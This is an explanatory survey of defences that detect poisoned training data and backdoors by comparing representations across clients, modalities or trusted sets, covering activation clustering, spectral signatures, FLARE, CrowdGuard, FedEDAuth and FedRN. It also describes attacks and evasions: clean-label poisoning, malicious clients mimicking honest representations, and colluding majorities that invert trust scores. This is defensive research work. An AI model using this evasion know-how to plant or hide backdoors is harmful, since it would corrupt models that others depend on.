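# Detecting poisoned training samples by comparing representations across data sources

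## Poisoned training data and the idea of comparing sources

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. Most organisations cannot produce enough data of their own, so they collect images from the web, pay crowd workers for labels or train jointly with other institutions. Anyone who contributes records can contribute altered ones. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and says that an attacker with little money could now control a fraction of the public datasets used to train models.

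Some defences use the fact that training data comes from several sources. They turn each record into a vector and check whether it matches what one would expect from the other sources or from another view of the same record. There is no single standard method, and these defences differ even in what they score. Some score individual records, some score whole sources, and some score the inputs that arrive once the model is in use.

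### Poisoned samples and backdoors

A poisoned sample is a training record that someone has added or altered to change the trained model's behaviour. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) sort the attacks by aim in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. Indiscriminate poisoning makes the model worse on everything, and targeted poisoning causes errors on specific inputs the attacker chose beforehand. Backdoor poisoning plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. Most detectors in this literature look for backdoors because a backdoored model does well on every test input that lacks the trigger, whereas indiscriminate poisoning shows up as a fall in test accuracy.

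In the standard example, an attacker takes photographs of stop signs, puts a small sticker on each sign, labels the photographs "speed limit" and adds them to the training set. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) explains that the resulting model classifies ordinary signs correctly but classifies any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign. This is dirty-label poison, because a person who looked at the photograph would see that the label is wrong.

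Clean-label poison carries the right label, and it is harder to make. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) first tried adding a trigger to correctly labelled pictures, such as pictures of birds labelled "bird". Even at 25 percent poisoning, the attack worked on more than half of the test images for only one class. A network can classify those pictures from the bird alone, so associating the trigger with the label does little to reduce its training error. Turner and colleagues therefore made the bird harder to recognise by altering each picture slightly, in the direction that most increased the error of a separate, already trained model, before adding the trigger. A person still sees a bird, but the network now learns the trigger more easily than the bird, so the backdoor works.

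A dirty-label attack leaves a mismatch between a record and its label that a detector can look for. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, rates clean-label attacks as far harder to detect because the attacker crafts the samples to lie on or near the legitimate data.

### Records as vectors

In a neural-network classifier, an encoder turns a record into a list of numbers, and a smaller function computes a class from that list. The list is called the record's representation, or embedding. Training shapes the encoder so that similar records have representations that lie close together. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes encoders that also learn from unlabelled images, by drawing together the representations of altered copies of one image and pushing apart those of different images.

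Suppose an encoder produced only two numbers, so that every street sign became an arrow from the corner of a sheet of graph paper. Clean stop signs point mostly to the right and clean speed-limit signs mostly upwards. The average of a class's vectors is its prototype: say (4, 1) for stop signs and (1, 4) for speed limits. Cosine similarity then measures how nearly two arrows point the same way, whatever their lengths:

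cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The value is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows in opposite directions. An ordinary speed-limit sign at (1, 3) has a similarity of 0.997 with the speed-limit prototype. A stop sign with a sticker, which the attacker has labelled "speed limit", is at (4, 2). Its similarity is 0.65 with the speed-limit prototype and 0.98 with the stop-sign prototype. Real encoders produce far more than two numbers, but the similarity is calculated in the same way.

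The picture assumes the poison has not influenced the encoder. If the encoder was trained on the stickered signs, it may well have learned to move their representations towards those of speed-limit signs.

### What counts as a source

"Source" here means any separable origin of evidence about a record, which covers three rather different situations.

Sources may be contributors who hold different records, such as two hospitals that each hold X-rays of their own patients. The hospitals can train one model without sharing the images by using federated learning, in which each participant (a client) keeps its data and sends out model updates or representations. When the clients hold different records with the same features, this is called horizontal federated learning. A suspicious X-ray at one hospital has no counterpart at the other, so an image labelled "pneumonia" has to be compared with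 all the images the other hospital labels "pneumonia", as a group.

In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different features of the same records. For example, a bank has a customer's payments and an online shop has the same customer's purchases. Because the bank's data on each customer can be paired with the shop's data on that customer, a detector can check whether the two are consistent.

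A third case is a photograph and its caption, which are two modalities of one record. They often come from the same web page and the same author, so an attacker may have supplied both. NIST notes that some studies found multimodal models more resilient to attack, while in others, attacks on all modalities at once succeeded.

Comparing clients is difficult because honest clients also differ from one another. A children's hospital and a geriatric clinic will produce different X-rays for the same diagnosis. Such data is non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), meaning that its distribution varies between clients for legitimate reasons. Disagreement between sources is therefore evidence of poisoning only to the extent that it exceeds the disagreement expected among honest clients.

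### From a vector to a decision

All the methods follow the same basic steps. An encoder turns each record into a vector, and the detector compares that vector with a reference, such as another client's prototype or the caption's vector. The detector then computes an inconsistency score, for example one minus the cosine similarity, which is 0.35 for the stickered stop sign above and 0.003 for the ordinary speed limit sign. The defender removes records that score above a threshold, gives them less weight in training, or sends them to a person for review. Methods that score whole clients follow the same steps with one vector or one score per client.

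Three numbers describe how well this works. Poison recall is the share of poisoned records that the detector flags, and the clean false-positive rate is the share of clean records that it flags; many papers call them TPR and FPR. The attack success rate belongs to the trained model. If T(x) is the input x with the trigger added and t is the class that the attacker wants, Turner and colleagues define it as

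Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ],

the share of test inputs from other classes that the model f assigns to t once the trigger is present.

A detector with a low false-positive rate can still flag more clean images than poisoned ones. Turner and colleagues tested a simple filter on 50,000 training images, of which 100 were poisoned. On such a set, a detector with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 percent would flag 100 poisoned images and 499 clean ones. A detector with high recall can also miss enough poisoned images for the attack to work. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) needed only 250 poisoned images to make a model misclassify more than 90 percent of triggered test images. An attacker who submits 5,000 such images and loses 95 percent of them to a detector still has 250 left. A study that reports only recall, without retraining the model and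 measuring the attack success rate, therefore doesn't show whether the detector stops the attack.

### Detectors that look inside one pool

The earliest detectors of this type had no second source. They took a single pooled dataset and searched it for a split.

Chen and colleagues' activation clustering method trains a network on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's activations for every training record. It groups these vectors by label, reduces each group to about ten dimensions and divides it into two clusters. The method assumes that the network gives a stickered stop sign and a real speed limit sign the same label for different reasons, and that their activations differ as a result. Since the clustering algorithm always returns two clusters, even for clean data, a further test has to decide whether either is suspect. The most reliable test retrains the model without one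 cluster and then uses it to classify that cluster. The retrained model classifies poisoned "speed limits" as stop signs. Another test, which needs less computation, compares cluster sizes, because clean classes tended to split fairly evenly (70 to 30 at worst), while poisoned classes split into a large clean part and a small poisoned one.

On handwritten digits with 10 percent poison, clustering the representations separated poisoned from clean images with nearly 100 percent accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6 percent accurate, which is a good reason to use representations.

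Spectral signatures, from the same year, give every record a score. For each label, Tran and colleagues compute the average representation R̂, subtract it from every record's representation R(xᵢ) and find the direction v along which the remainders vary most. The outlier score is

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)².

If the class contains a poisoned group that lies well away from the clean one, the records vary most along the line between the two groups, so poisoned records get high scores. The defender supplies an upper bound ε on the number of poisoned records, removes the 1.5ε highest-scoring records from each class and retrains. In the original experiments this often removed all of the poison. Tran and colleagues also prove that the method works whenever the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² bounds the variance within each group and ε now stands for the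 poisoned share. At 5 percent poison, this distance is about 11σ. They acknowledge that the constants are loose, but the method does depend on how far apart the groups are.

Attackers can remove the separation between poisoned and clean samples that spectral signatures rely on. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes clean-label poison that the method largely failed to detect. In the test, the defence processed 800 images at a time, 100 of them poisoned, with the class to search already known. With a threshold loose enough to flag 135 images, it found no poison in most of the class pairs and about half of it in one. False flags were also a concern early on, when a reviewer in NIPS's reviews of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) objected that nobody had checked the method against benign outliers. Researchers still adapt the method, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature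 in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code.

*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AGPD, a recent successor that compares gradient directions. It is based on the observation that a backdoored network moves poisoned and clean images of the target class to nearly the same place from very different starting points. For each image, AGPD computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations, then measures the angle between that gradient and the gradient of an image known to be clean. A class with an unusually wide spread of angles is a likely target of the attack, and AGPD first removes the images in that class that are furthest from the clean reference.

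Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, AGPD had an average recall of 96.66 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.17 percent. Average recall was 10.74 percent for spectral signatures and 6.57 percent for activation clustering. Yuan and colleagues, who developed AGPD, ran these tests themselves. They suspect that the high poisoning ratio partly explains activation clustering's low recall. The class sizes support this explanation, because if poisoned images equal to 10 percent of CIFAR-10 all go to one class, they are about as numerous as that class's clean images, and there is no small cluster to find. When the researchers spread the attack over five target classes, activation clustering's average recall rose to 86.88 percent.

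The basic version of AGPD caught none of the poisoned images when the attack used a fainter trigger designed to defeat it. This trigger worked on about half of the test images. A strengthened version of AGPD caught 99.52 percent of the poisoned images but also flagged 10.97 percent of the clean ones.

### What a second source can add

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both rely on an encoder trained on the suspect data and a class average that includes the suspect records. This is partly an advantage, because a network that has learned the trigger tends to amplify its signal, which Tran and colleagues could not find in raw pixels. But it also lets the attacker influence both a record's vector and the average the detector compares it with. Pan and colleagues tested detectors in 56 attack settings and found that the performance of most existing detectors varied greatly with the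 attack and the amount of poison, and that all the existing detectors missed the strongest clean-label attack.

A second data source provides a reference that the poisoner may not control. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 suspect images by how badly each label fitted. The 300 worst contained about 20 of the 100 poisoned images, whereas a random draw of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. About 80 poisoned images remained, even though this was dirty-label poison, the easy case. AGPD and ASSET also rely on a little outside data, with AGPD using at least one clean image per class and ASSET using a small clean set without labels. Comparison across sources replaces this hand-checked set with data from other contributors or another view of the same record.

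There is some theoretical reason to expect that comparing sources can help. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) contrasts two attackers. The first can corrupt a fixed fraction of the records in a single dataset, and earlier work had shown that this attacker can keep any learner from approaching the best possible error, however much data is available. The second can corrupt a fixed fraction of the sources as thoroughly as they like, but the paper proves that learning is still possible. The remaining sources stay intact, though methods that rely on agreement generally need a majority of sources to be honest. The theorem is about learning an accurate model, which a learner might do without identifying the poisoned records.

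## Scoring whole sources

The simplest way to compare sources is to give each one a single score. If the sources are hospitals, for example, each hospital's whole contribution is weighted in training by how well it agrees with a trusted sample or with the other hospitals' contributions. The defender only has to know which source each record came from. In federated learning, scoring whole clients is often the only option, since the server never sees the records. But a low score doesn't show which records are bad, and a source can score well even if a few of its records are bad.

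### Weighing datasets against a trusted sample

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, consider a learner with a small trusted dataset and several larger ones of unknown quality. Training on all the data would include any errors in the untrusted sources, while training only on the trusted data would waste the rest. Their algorithm compromises by giving each source a weight.

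The weight depends on how far the source departs from the trusted data. Let H be the set of models that training could produce, such as all linear classifiers. For a model h in this set, let εᵢ(h) be its average error on source i and ε_T(h) its average error on the trusted data. The discrepancy is the largest gap between the two errors that any model in H can produce:

dᵢ = sup over h in H of | εᵢ(h) − ε_T(h) |

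If a hospital has swapped the labels "pneumonia" and "healthy", a model that does well on the trusted X-rays does badly on that hospital's, so the discrepancy is large. The discrepancy is small when every model in H does about equally well on both sets of X-rays.

With two classes, the learner can search all possible models for the largest gap in error rate between two datasets by flipping every label in one dataset and training an ordinary classifier on both together. Flipping the labels turns an error rate of ε into 1 − ε, so a classifier that does well on the combined data must be right about one dataset's original labels and wrong about the other's. If the datasets agree, no such classifier exists and training does little better than chance.

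The learner then chooses the weights αᵢ, which are non-negative and sum to 1, to minimise

Σ αᵢ dᵢ + λ √( Σ αᵢ² / mᵢ ),

where mᵢ is the number of records in source i. The first term is small when the large weights go to sources with small discrepancies. The second is smallest when the weights are proportional to the number of records, so it favours using all the data. Both terms come from an upper bound that Konstantinov and Lampert prove on the trained model's error.

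The number λ sets the balance between the two. As λ grows without limit, the discrepancies stop mattering and the method pools all the sources. As λ shrinks to zero, all the weight goes to the source closest to the trusted data. If the trusted set is itself one of the sources, this means training on it alone. The learner picks λ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out parts of the trusted data.

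Suppose three hospitals hold 100 records each, with discrepancies of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.30. With λ = 1, splitting the weight equally between the first two gives a total of 0.121, while equal weights for all three give 0.191, so the third hospital is better left out. With λ = 10, the totals are 0.757 and 0.711, so the third hospital stays in despite its bad labels.

The first experiments used Amazon reviews of 957 products, with each product as a source and 100 trusted reviews of the product of interest. The weighted method misclassified 28.9 percent of test reviews, a modest improvement over training on the trusted reviews alone (30.1 percent) or pooling all the sources (31.2 percent). Nobody had tampered with the reviews, so the sources differed only because people write differently about different products, such as books and USB drives.

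In a harder test, the researchers divided photographs of animals into 60 groups of 500 images. They kept one group as trusted and corrupted up to all 59 of the others, for example by shuffling the labels or blurring the images. With 30 corrupted groups, the weighted method clearly beat pooling in 370 of 510 combinations of task and corruption and was never clearly worse. Methods that trained a model on each group and took a median worked only while fewer than half of the groups were corrupt. With all 59 corrupt, the weighted method did as well as training on the trusted group alone.

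None of these corruptions was a backdoor, and there is a simple reason to expect trouble with one. Suppose a share p of a source's records is poisoned and the rest follow the same distribution as the trusted data. If ε_P(h) is the model's error on the poisoned records, then

εᵢ(h) = (1 − p) ε_T(h) + p ε_P(h), so εᵢ(h) − ε_T(h) = p ( ε_P(h) − ε_T(h) ).

Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the discrepancy can never exceed the fraction of the source that is poisoned. A source with 2 percent poison has a discrepancy of at most 0.02. An error rate of 30 percent measured on 100 trusted records has a larger standard error, about 0.05, so the poison would hardly affect the weights.

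The method can also work when the data cannot leave its source. If the learner can share the trusted set, each source computes its own discrepancy and sends back only that number. A malicious source could lie, so Konstantinov and Lampert suggest secure hardware to guarantee a correct calculation. If the trusted set is confidential, the learner can instead ask the source for gradients and use them to estimate the discrepancy.

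### Comparing the models that clients send

Comparing a client's model parameters directly with those of other clients can miss an attack, because an attacker can train a malicious model with an added penalty that keeps its parameters close to those of honest clients. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) found in *FLARE* that such models still produced different representations of the same images.

FLARE requires no extra work from the clients. The server keeps ten clean images, runs each client's model on them and records the output of the penultimate layer, just before the final classification, which gives ten vectors per client. It then compares two clients' sets of vectors using maximum mean discrepancy, which adds up the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. The result is near zero when both sets look like samples from the same distribution.

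For every client, the server then lists the half of the clients whose vectors are closest. If client i appears on cᵢ lists, its trust score is

Sᵢ = exp(cᵢ) / Σₖ exp(cₖ),

and the server combines the updates in proportion to these scores. The exponential makes this nearly all-or-nothing, since a client on five lists receives 148 times the weight of a client on none. Wang and colleagues preferred counting lists to averaging distances because colluding attackers could submit almost identical models. Their tiny distances from one another would make their average distances look normal.

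The main experiments had ten clients, one of them malicious. Its backdoor used a natural feature as the trigger, such as stripes on clothing, so that the model would classify any striped garment as a sweater. Across three image datasets and two versions of the attack, FLARE cut the attack success rate to zero, while plain averaging left it between 8 and 92 percent. In the worst case, FLARE lowered accuracy on clean images by about three points. Wang and colleagues explain that a malicious update also contains useful knowledge from the attacker's clean data, which the server loses when it ignores the update.

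They also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and trained its model to imitate honest representations. In two training rounds this attacker evaded detection with a normal trust score, but the backdoor didn't work in those rounds. This is encouraging, but it is only one adaptive attack, and the people who built the defence designed it.

Ten images, all from one class in these experiments, give a narrow view of a model. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 clean test records from every class. The server runs each client's model on all of them and computes the cosine distance between the outputs for every pair of records. With ten classes, there are 1,000 records and 499,500 pairs. The resulting table, called a representational dissimilarity matrix, shows which records the model treats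 as similar.

The distance between two clients is one minus the Pearson correlation between their tables. Comparing tables has an advantage over comparing the vectors themselves, because two models can arrange the same records in the same way but along rotated axes, which changes the vectors but not the distances between records. For the same reason, the method can compare models with different architectures.

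Each client's score is its local outlier factor, which compares the density of clients around it with the density around its nearest neighbours. A client in the middle of the honest group scores about 1, and an isolated client scores higher. The server excludes clients above a threshold, typically 1.5, and then recomputes the scores, because several malicious clients can hide one another. Once the most obvious ones are excluded, the rest have mostly honest neighbours and stand out more.

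Zhang and colleagues tested this on three image and two text datasets with ten clients, up to four of them malicious. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect detection, averaged 0.982 when the clients' data had the same distribution and 0.97 when the distributions differed. When four clients attacked round after round, the attack success rate stayed below 5 percent on all five datasets.

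When several attackers are present, the server may have to lower the threshold, and to do so safely it needs to know how far apart honest clients normally are. Zhang and colleagues measure this in the early training rounds, when they expect attackers to hold back because averaging would erase an early backdoor. This could be a weakness, because an attacker who knew about it could misbehave early to inflate the measurement.

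Both methods require the server to own suitable clean data. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2024) consider that unrealistic, so in *CrowdGuard* the clients use their own data to inspect one another's models. Clients wouldn't normally want competitors to have their models, since a model can reveal information about its training data. CrowdGuard therefore sends the encrypted models to secure enclaves on the other clients' machines. An enclave is an isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read.

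Inside the enclave, a client's software runs every model on the client's own records. At each hidden layer, it measures how far each model's output has moved from the current global model's, and divides this by how far the output of the client's own model has moved. A ratio near 1 means the two models changed by about the same amount. The software reduces each model's ratios to a single number and tests statistically whether the numbers above the median are distributed like those below it. If they aren't, it splits the models into two clusters, rejects the smaller cluster and repeats the test. The client then sends the server one vote per model.

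Malicious clients also vote, and they can feed their enclaves false data. The server therefore divides the voting lists into two clusters and adopts the most common list in the larger one. Rieger and colleagues found plain majority voting too fragile because, if 49 percent of the clients are malicious and vote for one another's models, a mistaken vote by an honest client can let a poisoned model through.

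In the standard test, nine of 20 clients were malicious, and CrowdGuard rejected all nine of their models and kept all eleven honest ones. Without a defence, the backdoor worked on 80 percent of triggered images. Rieger and colleagues report the same separation in every other setting they tried, except in the first round of training from a randomly initialized model. In that round, CrowdGuard accepted every model, but the attack failed to implant the backdoor. Checking 20 models inside an enclave took 29.5 seconds on average.

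CrowdGuard's perfect results across so many settings should be treated with some caution, because they come from two small-image benchmarks and attacks that the researchers ran themselves. Still, CrowdGuard may be hard to evade because attackers can tune a model to look normal on their own data, but not on the private data of the clients who will inspect it.

### Comparing embeddings with a trusted set

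The server can also ask clients for the representations of their records before training starts. *FedEDAuth* (Lodge, Aklekar and colleagues, 2026) does this for companies that jointly train a detector of counterfeit computer chips. An independent authentication server gives every client the same fixed encoder, and each client sends back an embedding and a label for every image it holds. Because the clients never train this encoder, poisoned samples can't influence it.

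The authentication server compares these embeddings with those of a trusted set of chip images and computes three quantities for each client:

- The outlier fraction F is the share of the client's embeddings that lie unusually far from the trusted average for their class. The server measures distance relative to the natural spread of the class and sets the limit at a high percentile of the trusted images' own distances, such as the 99th.
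- The mean shift M is the distance between the client's average embedding for a class and the trusted average, averaged over the classes.
- The micro-cluster score C is high if some of the client's embeddings form a tight group away from the trusted ones, as images with the same trigger often do.

The suspicion score is w_F Fᵖ + w_M M + w_C C, where the person running the system chooses the weights and the exponent p. In the experiments, the outlier fraction had the most weight.

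Five of the 50 clients were malicious and added faint scratches to all their images, both authentic and counterfeit. These five had the highest suspicion scores in every trial, and no honest client was flagged. But when the attackers altered only half of their images, one of the five overlapped with the honest group. Lodge and colleagues argue that such weak poisoning does little harm because averaging dilutes it.

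The evidence for that claim is thin. Even the full attack reduced the accuracy of ordinary federated averaging only from 94.47 to 93.01 percent, and the study reports no attack success rate, so a weak backdoor could still be working.

A malicious client could also evade the check by computing its embeddings from clean images and then training on poisoned ones. Lodge and colleagues leave the study of attackers who know about the defence to future work.

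### Clients that vary too little

All the methods so far treat distance from the other sources, or from trusted data, as the sign of an attack. Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025), in *Defending the Edge*, present examples in which malicious clients' representations lie among the honest ones. Their defence, FeRA, instead looks for clients whose representations vary too little. An attacker needs the trigger to keep working for hundreds of training rounds while honest updates pull the model in other directions, and they argue that this requires unusually consistent behaviour.

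The FeRA server runs the clients' models on 64 records of its own. It flags a client if the representations have low variance, the update scores low on a measure of directional alignment, and the client closely resembles other clients. A separate filter flags suspiciously large updates, because some attackers enlarge their updates to dominate the average. Obioma and colleagues tested FeRA on six datasets against nine attacks. When the clients' data differed, backdoors worked on about 1.67 percent of triggered inputs on average, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed within 1.5 percent of its level without an attack.

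FLARE assigns more trust to a client that resembles many others, while FeRA counts the same resemblance against it. Both can be right, because some attackers produce unusual models and others submit coordinated ones that blend in. But honest clients can also resemble one another, for example two clinics that see the same kind of patient.

The CrowdGuard experiments included FoolsGold, an older defence that treats similar updates as a sign of collusion. FoolsGold caught every malicious client but kept only 9 percent of the honest ones, and accuracy fell to 10 percent, which is chance level for ten classes. Rieger and colleagues attribute this to honest clients having similar data. FeRA requires three signs to coincide, which should reduce the problem, though a clinic that sees mostly one disease could plausibly show all three.

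### How a few bad records hide in a large client

Suppose a client holds 1,000 records and an attacker has altered 20 of them, which is 2 percent. Each alteration moves the record's representation by 1.0 in the same direction. The client's average then moves by

0.02 × 1.0 = 0.02.

If the averages of honest clients differ by about 0.1 because their patients differ, an attacker's shift of 0.02 won't stand out. The attacker would have to alter 10 percent of the records to shift the average by 0.1. Collecting more data from each client doesn't help, because the differences between honest clients are real and not sampling error.

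Poisoning 2 percent of a large source can be enough to plant a backdoor. Tran and colleagues planted a working one with 250 images, which would be 2 percent of a source with 12,500 images.

Counting outliers works better than averaging. If the limit is the 99th percentile, about 10 of 1,000 clean records lie beyond it by chance. If the 20 altered records also lie beyond it, the count rises to about 30. That would be noticeable if every honest client stayed close to 10, but an honest client with unusual patients might have 50. Lodge and colleagues expect the margin to narrow when clients' data differs more. Even when the count exposes the client, rejecting it discards 980 good records to remove 20 bad ones. Scoring each record separately, which other clients can help with, avoids that loss.

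The arithmetic doesn't apply directly to methods that compare models. A network can learn a trigger thoroughly from a small share of its training data, so the model may change more than the average of the data does. But the inspection data normally contains no triggers, so the server or the inspecting client sees only the backdoor's side effects on ordinary records. The experiments mostly used heavy poisoning, so it is unclear whether these side effects are still visible when an attacker poisons very little of the data.

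| Study | Poisoned share of a malicious client's records | Malicious share of clients | Clean data that the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Attacker shapes the model directly | 5 to 30% | 10 records |
| Rieger and colleagues | 10 to 90% | 1 to 49% | None beyond the clients' own |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20% for images, 5% for text | 0 to 40% | 100 records per class |
| Lodge and colleagues | 50 to 100% | 10% | A trusted reference set |

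None of these ranges goes as low as 2 percent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could avoid detection by poisoning less, but argue that the backdoor would then have a negligible effect on the global model. That is plausible for a single malicious client whose update the server averages with nine honest ones, but less obvious when four out of ten clients are malicious and each poisons a little in every round.

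### When most clients are dishonest

Any method that judges clients by comparing them with one another needs an honest majority, as FLARE's lists illustrate. Suppose there are ten clients, and the three malicious ones have similar representations that lie far from those of the seven honest ones. Each client's list has five places. The honest clients' lists contain only other honest clients, so each malicious client appears only on the lists of the other two malicious clients. The honest clients appear on more than six lists each, on average, and receive roughly 70 times the weight of a malicious one.

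If six of the ten clients are malicious, each one fills its list with the other five, so every malicious client appears on at least five lists. Each honest client appears on only three, those of the other honest clients. The defence then helps the attacker by giving every malicious client at least seven times the weight of an honest one.

Real clients don't separate this neatly, and the method can fail well before half of them are malicious. Wang and colleagues assume only that attackers are a minority, but they report that FLARE is highly effective when attackers make up less than 30 percent of clients and that detection is difficult above that level. CrowdGuard still worked with 49 malicious clients out of 100, but it too rejects the smaller cluster of models and the smaller cluster of votes, so it must fail once the malicious clusters are larger.

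An honest majority among all clients also doesn't guarantee one among the clients that do the checking. If some clients lack secure enclaves, CrowdGuard can use a sample of the others as inspectors, and that sample could by chance be mostly malicious. Rieger and colleagues calculate that this is very unlikely when attackers are few, even if only 50 of 1,000 clients inspect. An attacker who can register unlimited fake clients is a greater danger, because they can create a majority.

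With trusted data, a defender doesn't need most sources to be honest. When Konstantinov and Lampert corrupted all 59 untrusted groups, their method still did no worse than training on the trusted group alone. FedEDAuth also scores each client against a trusted reference set, so adding more malicious clients would not make any one of them look more normal. However, the trusted set must be large and varied enough to represent honest clients. Lodge and colleagues note that a poor reference set would make honest clients look more like outliers.

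### When every source carries the poison

Comparing sources also requires that the poison be spread unevenly among them. Suppose ten companies each collect images from the same website, and an attacker has altered 2 percent of that site's images. The companies are honest, but their datasets all contain the same backdoor. Their models resemble one another as closely as they would without it, so FLARE finds no distant client and the local outlier factors stay near 1. CrowdGuard has an additional problem because each client measures the others against its own model, which it assumes is clean.

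The weighting formula shows the same failure mathematically. If the poison raises every untrusted source's discrepancy by the same amount c, the first term of the objective becomes

Σ αᵢ (dᵢ + c) = Σ αᵢ dᵢ + c,

because the weights sum to 1. The extra c is the same whatever weights the learner chooses, so the best weights are exactly what they were before. Only a trusted set included among the sources can gain from the change, since its own discrepancy doesn't rise.

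The theorem that Konstantinov and colleagues proved in 2020 does not apply here either, because it assumes that the attacker leaves some sources intact. An attacker who poisons a small part of every source is in much the same position as one who corrupts a fixed fraction of a single pooled dataset.

The trusted reference set has to come from somewhere the attacker didn't reach. If the ten companies take their reference images from the same website as their training images, the reference set will contain the poison too.

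## Scoring a client's records with other clients' help

Other clients can help find a client's poisoned records without seeing them. They can send the client a class average or a whole model trained on their own data for it to compare its records with.

### An example with three hospitals

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published method. A hospital wants to check its X-rays labelled "pneumonia", and three other hospitals each send the average representation of their own pneumonia X-rays. As on the graph paper earlier, each representation has only two numbers, so an angle is enough to give its direction. The three averages lie at 10, 15 and 20 degrees. For each of its X-rays, the hospital measures the angle to every average, takes the median and computes

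s = 1 − cos(median angle).

| Record | Direction | Angles to the three averages | Median | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 12° | 2°, 3°, 8° | 3° | 0.001 |
| Rare but clean | 60° | 50°, 45°, 40° | 45° | 0.29 |
| Poisoned | 80° | 70°, 65°, 60° | 65° | 0.58 |

The median protects against one dishonest hospital. If the third hospital reported an average at 80 degrees to match the poison, the poisoned record's angles would be 70, 65 and 0 degrees, and the median would still be 65. The mean would fall from 65 to 45 degrees, giving the poisoned record the same score as the rare record. If two of the three hospitals lied this way, the median would fail too.

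The rare record is harder to handle. It might come from a child in a hospital that mostly treats adults. Nobody has tampered with it, yet it scores about 200 times as high as the typical record. A threshold of 0.4 would keep it and remove the poison, but only because the poison in this example lies further out. The score alone can't distinguish a rare record from a poisoned one, so keeping rare records requires other evidence.

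### Why the vectors need a common space

These angles are meaningful only if the same encoder, or nearly the same one, produced all the vectors. Suppose the three hospitals had trained their own encoder, which arranged the X-rays the same way but rotated by 90 degrees. Their averages would lie at 100, 105 and 110 degrees. The typical record at 12 degrees would then have a median angle of 93 degrees and a score of 1.05, far worse than the poisoned record's score in the original example.

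Zhang and colleagues avoid the rotation problem by comparing distances between pairs of records, but their server runs the same records through every model, so hospitals that cannot exchange X-rays need another solution. The simplest is to give every client the same fixed encoder, as in FedEDAuth, though an encoder trained on other images may miss details that matter for the task. Clients can also train an encoder jointly, or start each round from the same global model and train it only briefly, so that their encoders stay similar.

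Alternatively, a client can send its whole model, and the receiving client runs its own records through it. The vectors don't have to match across models because the receiving client compares only class probabilities, and a class such as "pneumonia" means the same thing in every model.

### Judging records by other clients' models

*FedRN* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2022) sends whole models between clients to find wrong labels. It relies on the known tendency of neural networks to learn correctly labelled records first and memorise wrongly labelled ones later. Until then, the wrongly labelled records have a high loss, meaning that the model gives a low probability to the label on the record. But a client with many wrong labels trains a poor model, whose losses are unreliable for finding them. FedRN lets that client use the models of one or two "reliable neighbours".

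The server chooses the neighbours. For client c and possible neighbour n, the reliability score is

R(c, n) = α · Exp(n) + (1 − α) · Sim(c, n).

Exp(n), the neighbour's expertise, is the accuracy of the neighbour's model on its own training data, rescaled so that the best client gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Clean labels are easier to learn, and in the experiments training accuracy tracked the amount of label noise with a correlation above 0.93. Sim(c, n) estimates how similar the two clients' mixes of classes are. Every client feeds the same image of random noise to its model, and the server computes the cosine similarity between the two clients' class probabilities. A model trained mostly on cats and dogs will tend to give those classes high probabilities even when the input is noise. Kim and colleagues set α to 0.6.

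The client then checks its records in three steps:

1. It adapts the final layer of each borrowed model to its own data, training for one pass over the records that its own model considers clean.
2. It computes every record's loss under each model, including its own. The losses tend to form two humps, so it fits a mixture of two bell curves to each model's losses and works out the probability that a record belongs to the low-loss curve.
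3. It averages these probabilities across the models, weighted by reliability, and trains only on records with an average above 0.5.

Suppose the client has the lowest training accuracy of all. Its own reliability is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, because its similarity to itself is 1. With two neighbours at 0.8 each, the weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The client's own model has memorised a mislabelled record and gives it a 0.9 probability of being clean, while the neighbours' models give it 0.2 and 0.3. The average is

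0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.38,

so the client leaves the record out.

In one of the hardest tests, 100 clients each held CIFAR-10 images from at most two of the ten classes. The share of wrong labels rose from zero at the first client to 80 percent at the last. Plain federated averaging reached 38.69 percent accuracy and the best competing method 58.18 percent. FedRN with two neighbours reached 62.94 percent, not far below the 67.19 percent from training on the correctly labelled images alone. With two randomly chosen neighbours it reached 60.11 percent, so even neighbours picked at random helped. On web photographs with about 20 percent naturally wrong labels, FedRN improved on plain averaging by much less, from 20.80 to 22.76 percent.

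Accuracy in the hard test fell from 62.94 to 51.36 percent when the final layer wasn't adapted. A model from a neighbour that has hardly seen a client's classes gives high losses even to correct labels, so clients that send whole models still need some shared basis for comparison.

### When a high loss only means a rare class

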